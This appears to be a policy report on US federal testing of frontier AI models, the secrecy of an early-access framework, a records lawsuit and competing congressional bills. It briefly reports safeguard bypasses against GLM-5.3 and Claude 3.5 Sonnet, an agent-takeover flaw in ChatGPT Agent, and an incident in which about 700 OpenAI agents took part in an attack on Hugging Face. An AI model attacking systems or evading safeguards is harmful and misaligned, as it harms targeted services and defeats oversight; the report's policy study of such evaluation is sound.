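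Readers can learn something about American models from the comparisons in these reports. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives separate scores for GPT-5, Opus 4 and gpt-oss on eight benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5%, GPT-5 65.6% and Opus 4 66.7%. The evaluation also covers censorship and popularity. In the month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, a tenth as often as DeepSeek's R1 was in its first month.

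The Kimi K3 assessment is less informative about American models. In their written findings, UK AISI and CAISI give averages for the "most cyber-capable" American models without naming them. On average, these models reached step 28.5 of a 32-step network attack, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. They also averaged 20 successes in 41 attack-building tasks. If there were two models, each could have succeeded at 20 tasks, or one at 35 and the other at 5. The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so a customer could not reproduce these figures with the public versions.

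This doesn't seem to be a fixed policy. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published six days earlier, names the American models it uses for comparison, including GPT-5.2 for overall ability. It also reports that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The full report is 21 pages long and explains the methods, which is more than CAISI has published about any American model since 2024.

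The public can also compare CAISSI's findings on Chinese models with other people's. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 twelve days after CAISSI assessed it. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated attempts, but none worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and gains from the comparison, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

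### What only the developers disclose

Because CAISSI shares its results with developers in confidence, each developer largely decides what becomes known about its own models.

Some of these disclosures are useful. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found a way for an attacker to take over the computer ChatGPT Agent was using, and that OpenAI had fixed the problem within one business day. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the centre had a very favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, but NIST has not published the tests behind that opinion.

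A company has more reason to publicise praise and faults it has fixed than faults it can't fix. If a developer releases a model without mentioning CAISI, the public can't easily tell why. The centre may not have tested the model, or it may have found something embarrassing.

Developers can be much more open when they choose to. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page report on its models' July attack on Hugging Face. It also invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes how these groups used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the work of roughly 1,200 AI agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. OpenAI badly needed to restore trust, so other companies may not be as open about less public failures. Still, the case shows that a detailed account can appear within about six weeks of a serious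 incident.

### The unpublished framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary early-access framework under Executive Order 14409 was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework was not. An official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

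The best-known detail, the exclusion of open models, appeared in Axios the next day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported it on August 5. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released the text. It remained unreleased in early December, and by then the government had given formal reasons for keeping it secret.

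#### What the lawsuit asks for

Protect Democracy is a non-profit that campaigns and sues to limit what it considers abuses of executive power. On August 7 it requested records under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. It received none, and on September 1 it sued the national cyber director's office, the science adviser's office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

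Protect Democracy is seeking the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of participants and the terms for joining Gold Eagle. It is not seeking the classified benchmarks or the threshold. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order makes only the benchmarking classified. The memorandum asks the court to have the agencies search for the records by September 15 and, by September 30, release them or justify withholding them.

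They wanted a quick answer partly because Congress had to decide whether to renew legal protections for companies that share information with Gold Eagle. California legislators were also about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. New models came out every few weeks, so a ruling a year later might concern rules that officials had already replaced.

The complaint calls the arrangements a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. This overstates the order, which lets a developer release a model whatever the test results. But the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that June, so a developer might reasonably doubt that the scheme is fully voluntary. The lawsuit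 can't settle that question because it concerns access to records, not whether the scheme is lawful.

#### The refusal of October 30

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the cyber director's letter of October 30, written for all four defendants. The office had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all.

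With the letter came a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it:

- The framework, a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24. This is the only record the government identified as covering the legal basis for the framework and Gold Eagle.
- Emails to AI companies and one Commerce Department letter, 28 records in all, naming trusted partners approved to use a covered model before its release. They date from June 25 to September 17.

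The government's case for withholding the framework has some weak points. It relies partly on the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified material, but in August an official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order on classified information allows them to classify a record even after someone has requested it, but only under the direction of a senior official and only if the government has not already made the information public. A court might also ask how officials shared the text with companies.

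The government also cites the exemption for internal government communications. This exemption protects advice given before a decision better than it protects a finished policy, so it fits the draft order better than the framework. But it can also cover some communications with the president, so the government may still win. A third ground is the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, but that law mainly protects what companies tell the government, and the framework went from the government to companies.

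The government has a stronger case for withholding the emails. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to the cyber director's office, and another exemption protects confidential business information.

No ruling on any of these grounds is publicly known. If the case continues, a judge could read the seven pages in private and order the government to release the parts that no exemption covers. The government says it can't separate out any such parts.

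#### What the index reveals

The index is also the best public evidence that officials have used the trusted-partner system. In August the NSA's deputy director would not say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased model. The index shows that officials were approving organisations for early access to at least one model they described as covered, and kept doing so for almost seven weeks after finishing the framework. The earliest messages may concern Mythos 5, because the Commerce Department let about 100 organisations use it again on June 26.

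The emails also suggest that companies proposed their own customers and the government approved some or all of them. If so, a small utility that isn't already a customer of an AI developer might never get on the list. It would be worth knowing whether this happens, because early access under the order was meant to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The index lists no record described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. There may be no written terms, or another agency may hold them. CISA, for example, helps run the clearinghouse but is not a defendant.

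### What outsiders can still use

Audits are among the best sources because auditors can demand records that the public can't see, as GAO did with the sector assessments. They are also slow, and GAO finished that audit almost eleven months after the agencies submitted the assessments.

The Congressional Research Service works faster. It published an explanation of Executive Order 14409 about five weeks after the president signed it, and raised questions about funding. But its analysts mostly explain public documents, so they are better at finding gaps in an order than at discovering what happened in a laboratory.

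Federal law generally requires advisory committees to meet in public and make their papers available. Officials' slides for these committees sometimes include details that press releases leave out. NIST's presentations in 2026, for example, listed members of the TRAINS taskforce and explained how it would spend a larger budget. The slides are brief, though, and officials choose what to include.

Most civilian agencies must also publish a yearly list of their own uses of AI. Each list shows whether the agency uses AI to detect intruders, for example, and which uses it considers high-impact. The lists leave out intelligence agencies and private operators, so they can't show which AI tools run the power grid. They also don't describe test results.

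Anyone can also file a records request, and even a refusal may be informative if the agency produces a Vaughn index, which lists the records it withheld and its reasons for withholding them. But an agency normally has to produce one only after someone sues, and a local newspaper that wants to know about AI in its water system may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

### The case for secrecy

#### Leaked tests

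If test questions become public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model can really solve 40% of the tasks in a test, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. Its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%

A tester could mistake those 12 extra points for real progress in hacking or chemistry. That is a good reason to keep the questions private, but not the score. CAISI already publishes DeepSeek's results on private benchmarks without releasing the tasks, and it could do the same for American models. It could also publish old questions once it has replaced them, so outsiders could check whether they were fair.

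#### Help for attackers

A criminal could learn from a detailed report which model to use or how to get past its safeguards. An NSA report might also reveal which American networks the agency considers weak. Officials should keep those details secret and give a developer time to fix a bypass before anyone describes it publicly.

General scores are less sensitive. CAISI publicly reported that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model for cyberattacks, and anyone can download that model and remove its safeguards. If publishing that was acceptable, publishing a similar score for a closed American model seems acceptable too, since its developer can watch for misuse and block accounts. Developers often advertise such abilities themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

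American models are more capable, so their misuse could do more harm. That may justify waiting to tell the public about a model until its developer has tested the safeguards, but not permanent silence about one that millions of people already use.

#### Trade secrets and cooperation

Probably the most serious objection to publishing more is that developers might stop sharing their unreleased models with CAISI if a report could reveal their plans, help a competitor or frighten investors.

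Two reports from 2024 are encouraging because they show that a developer may tolerate an unflattering result if it is published after release and without technical secrets. The centre reported that testers had got past most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards, yet Anthropic kept working with the centre and later renegotiated its agreement. OpenAI did the same after the report on o1. Two reports are a small sample, however, and the companies now have far more money at stake.

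CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools that let outsiders analyse data without seeing all of it. Independent researchers might one day use these tools to check a result without receiving the model or the test questions.

### Facts the government could publish at little risk

Officials could release several kinds of information without revealing a test question, an attack method or a company's design:

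- The framework's procedures, with any classified passages removed. Developers would learn what to submit and how long the review takes, and attackers would learn almost nothing.
- The criteria for trusted partners, and the number approved in each sector. This would show whether hospitals and water systems are getting access, without naming customers or telling thieves where to look for an unreleased model.
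- The names of American models that CAISSI or the NSA has tested, published after release. A date and the general subject of the tests would be enough to show whether a developer's silence means that nobody looked.
- The legal basis for the early-access scheme. If it rests on the president's general authority and the developers' consent, officials could say so in a sentence.
- The sectors whose AI assessments lacked estimates of likelihood or harm. This would reveal gaps in an agency's analysis but not the location of a weak substation.

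Officials could publish most of these facts immediately. Test scores for American models need more care, and a sensible default would be to publish them after a short delay following the model's release. A score published after the developer has replaced the model is of little use to anyone choosing one. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 within about a month of the model's release, although it did not need Z.ai's consent.

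The hardest decision is whether to publish the names of trusted partners. Publishing them would make favouritism easier to detect and let competitors see who had an advantage, but it would also give foreign hackers a list of places to steal a powerful model from. Officials could show the list to the relevant committees of Congress and publish it later, once the model is generally available and there is less reason to steal it from a partner.

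## Should one agency be in charge?

One agency could sensibly receive unreleased models, collect test results and give developers a single answer. It could not do all the evaluating itself, because much of the necessary knowledge is secret or held by specialists in power grids, banks and water systems. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who should examine the models. The administration prefers to keep testing voluntary.

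### What a single lead would fix

The best evidence for a single lead comes from June 2026, when the NSA reportedly wanted export controls on Anthropic's new models but the company, according to a source close to it, had heard no objection. An office required to collect objections and reply by a fixed date would probably have found the disagreement before the release. But the other agencies would have to accept its reply as the government's. Developers would gain little if the Treasury or the NSA could overrule it the next day.

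A lead agency could also make better use of scarce experts. Suppose CAISI and the NSA each have a team that can test two models a month. If developers send four models to CAISI one month and none to the NSA, two models wait while the NSA's team has nothing to do. A shared team could test all four. Sharing a team works only if the testers can do one another's jobs. A specialist in network attacks could work for either agency after getting a clearance, but could not stand in for a weapons physicist or a bank examiner.

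Finally, a lead agency would be the obvious one to handle problems that no agency's mandate covers, such as classified testing for biological dangers, if Congress or the president defined its job broadly enough. Executive Order 14409, for example, names leads for its tasks but covers only cyber capabilities.

### What a merger could lose

Sector knowledge is hard to transfer to a central agency. The agency could hire an engineer who understands chlorine pumps, but it would need similar people for sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, and they would gradually lose touch with the operators. This is a good reason to leave the power grid with the Energy Department, which has laboratories and testbeds. The case for leaving water with the EPA is weaker, because the EPA has no publicly known facility for testing AI that runs water treatment.

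The Energy Department's classified expertise is a reason to keep its laboratories separate, but the government could still put one agency in the lead. The department's weapons experts could stay where they are and test a model whenever the lead agency asked.

Divided work can also catch mistakes. Suppose two agencies each overlook a dangerous ability in 20% of the models that have it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both overlook it is

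0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4%. If they use the same benchmark and make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 20% and the second test adds nothing. The agencies must also compare their results.

Resilience is a more doubtful benefit of dividing the work, because the division protects a task only when a second agency can do it. CISA lost almost a third of its staff, and the Energy Department still opened two testbeds, but no other agency took over CISA's job of comparing risks across sectors.

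### How other federal arrangements compare

In aviation, one body investigates accidents and another regulates. The National Transportation Safety Board leads investigations of civil air crashes, with airlines and manufacturers taking part under its direction. The board can't impose rules, so it sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must answer within 90 days but may reject them. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticise the department freely.

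A similar body could have investigated the incidents involving OpenAI's agents on federal websites, which no agency is publicly known to have examined together. It should probably be separate from any agency that licenses models, because a licensing mistake might have contributed to an incident. It would also need a legal right to developers' records because, unlike an airliner crash, an agent's misbehaviour may leave evidence only on the developer's own computers.

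Aviation also provides some support for having a tester without regulatory power. Since 1976 NASA has collected pilots' confidential reports of errors and dangerous situations, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. CAISI could keep a similar role even if Congress created a regulator beside it.

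A single regulator does not guarantee good evaluation. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and inquiries found that the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees.

Food safety is the usual example of work badly divided between agencies. The FDA oversees a factory that makes frozen cheese pizza, and the Department of Agriculture oversees one that makes pepperoni pizza. Agriculture inspects the pepperoni factory every day it operates, while the FDA may inspect the cheese factory only once in several years. GAO has listed federal food safety oversight as a high-risk area since 2007, and Congress has never adopted a proposal for a single food agency.

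AI oversight has similar inconsistencies. For example, software that detects strokes gets strict review, while software that controls chlorine gets none. But a merger is less attractive for AI than for food inspection. Inspecting the two pizza factories takes much the same skills, whereas nuclear weapons laboratories and bank supervisors have much less in common.

Mergers are also slow. Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003, and GAO put the merger on its high-risk list that year. AI testers face new models every few weeks and would struggle to keep up during a long reorganisation. A lead agency with the power to request tests and collect results would bring most of the benefits of a merger without moving any laboratories.

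### Where the bills would put evaluation

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Main federal power |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | CAISSI, voluntarily; outside auditors for developers' safety plans | Commerce could set minimum quality standards |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026, revised in November) | Private verifiers | Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Independent verifiers | A developer would need approval before release |
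| SAFE AI Act (draft, late 2026) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Commerce could block a release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Developers would have to submit models for testing |

As publicly described, none of these proposals would take classified cyber testing from the NSA or sector evaluation from the agencies that do it now. The NSA's work would continue under Executive Order 14409 until a president changed it, and the sector agencies would keep their statutory duties. A Commerce regulator would therefore lead on models but not on all AI security work. It would need the NSA's findings, so a good bill would require the NSA to share them.

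#### The Great American AI Act

This draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would change the division of work least. It would establish CAISSI in law, under its earlier name of CAISI, to write voluntary guidelines and standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, who would oversee evaluations of American and competitors' systems (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The testing programme would remain voluntary (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

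The draft would place firmer duties on large developers, which would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In return, it would block state laws on AI model development for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the rest of the draft as largely putting existing programmes into law.

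#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with members of both parties. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no task for CAISSI or the NSA.

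The July version applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023. Only the largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough that a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is partly a political judgement, since it requires deciding how much scientific progress would justify a small chance of mass death.

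Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. A developer that learned to train dangerous models with computing below the threshold could therefore escape the law altogether.

Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports the bill, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real outcomes, can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. The bill does require Commerce to revoke the licence of a verifier whose models turn out to be unsafe, with some exceptions. But catastrophes are rare, so a bad verifier could look good for a long time. If it approved a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a clean record after ten years would be

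0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. Developers would also choose and hire their own verifiers, and might prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and yearly GAO reports on the verifiers' independence.

Under FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud services, outside assessors examine a service and the government makes the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists recommends copying this arrangement as a check on the NSA's judgement of frontier models. The precedent offers some reassurance, but under FedRAMP the government is also a customer and can refuse to buy a service it doubts.

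The emergency powers in the July bill would have changed the dispute over Fable 5. Commerce would have had to state its reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days, and Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing at which Commerce had to justify the order.

Under the bill, no other federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still have avoided these limits by giving a different reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology. It is unclear whether Amazon's discovery would have qualified. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", and other models on the market could reportedly do the same task. But the bill's exception for public information counts only sources other than AI models, so the availability of those models might not have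 mattered.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a more practical problem. The bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. A new office could easily miss that deadline, and the largest developers would have no verifiers to hire until it licensed some.

Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19, so some of these details may have changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though he and Trahan are still talking.

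#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, and the regulator would rely on independent verifiers instead of testing models itself. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, describe this as formalising the administration's current approach. That description fits what Commerce did in June better than it fits the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. With licensing, developers would at least know who makes the decision. CAISI's role under the bill is unclear, but it could supply the testing methods.

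The SAFE AI Act would change CAISSI most. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published its outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released or internally used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others.

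CAISSI could also limit how fast a company's models became more capable and require human oversight of AI research. These new powers would make it a regulator of companies that now cooperate by choice.

Testing inside companies would stop developers from withholding models, but it would need far more people than CAISI could hire, even with the larger budget NIST has requested. Evaluators who spend years at one company may also start to adopt its views. Bank supervisors try to reduce this risk by rotating senior examiners.

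#### Energy or Homeland Security instead of Commerce

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. CAISI could continue its voluntary tests, but would probably no longer be developers' main contact.

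The Energy Department has supercomputers, secure facilities and scientists with clearances, so it could fill the gap in classified chemical and biological testing more easily than Commerce could. But it has less experience with ordinary commercial software, and its Genesis Mission gives it a stake in AI's success.

Commerce has a similar conflict, because CAISI also promotes American AI. Congress has removed such conflicts before. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1996 it ended the FAA's duty to promote aviation. A bill that makes Commerce the regulator would be stronger if it moved CAISI's promotional tasks elsewhere.

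Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would send frontier developers' regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security and have the Federal Trade Commission write rules on minimum safeguards, according to a summary from her office. This would bring the reports closer to CISA and the operators it helps, but farther from the people who test models.

### The case for voluntary testing

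The administration's main argument is that heavy restrictions could make America lose its lead in AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes federal opposition to state AI laws to the same concern about overregulation. A review before release would shorten that lead, but only by a limited amount. China's GLM-5.2 roughly matched an American model four months older at cyber tasks, and a 30-day wait would use up about a quarter of a lead that size. The loss would not grow with each release, because a company could keep developing its next model while the government tested the current one. A slow or unpredictable licensing office would do more damage than a fixed wait.

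Flexibility is a better argument. The agencies are still learning how to test models, and CAISSI can change a benchmark in weeks, while Congress might take years to correct a bad definition. Voluntary agreements have also given CAISSI access to unreleased models. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

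Not all AI companies want the work to stay voluntary. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) says the biggest ones are "clamoring for regulation", and Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. These companies may still prefer a weak law to a strong one. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

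In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for enforceable government standards and mandatory, independent audits. Companies' past cooperation only partly answers this objection, because a company with something to hide may not cooperate.

Testing is also less voluntary than the administration suggests, because after the June export controls, a developer that declines has reason to fear a sudden order from Commerce. A narrow law could preserve most of the flexibility by requiring developers to provide access and report incidents while letting the agencies choose the test methods. Developers could no longer refuse testing, but they would know the rules in advance.

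### Prospects in the next Congress

All of these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. By mid-September 2026, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

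Democrats will control both houses from January, which helps Trahan and Schiff most. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington is also in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee as a result. In October she published six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants the federal government to have a part in testing.

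Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who favour compromise and those who want sweeping rules. Representative Lieu opposed the draft Great American AI Act because it left out too many issues, and said a House Democratic commission would offer its own framework by the end of 2026 (860 AM The Answer, *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*). Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

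Republican votes will still matter, because most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

A law that made CAISI permanent and required incident reports and audits seems more likely than a licensing system, because members of both parties have already supported those measures and the White House could accept them without dropping its opposition to licences. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill also has sponsors from both parties, but it would have to overcome the growing preference for Commerce.

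Of the three bills that would create a Commerce regulator, only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer in early December. Its emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Trump signed it on the new Congress's first day, those measures would not apply until July 2028.
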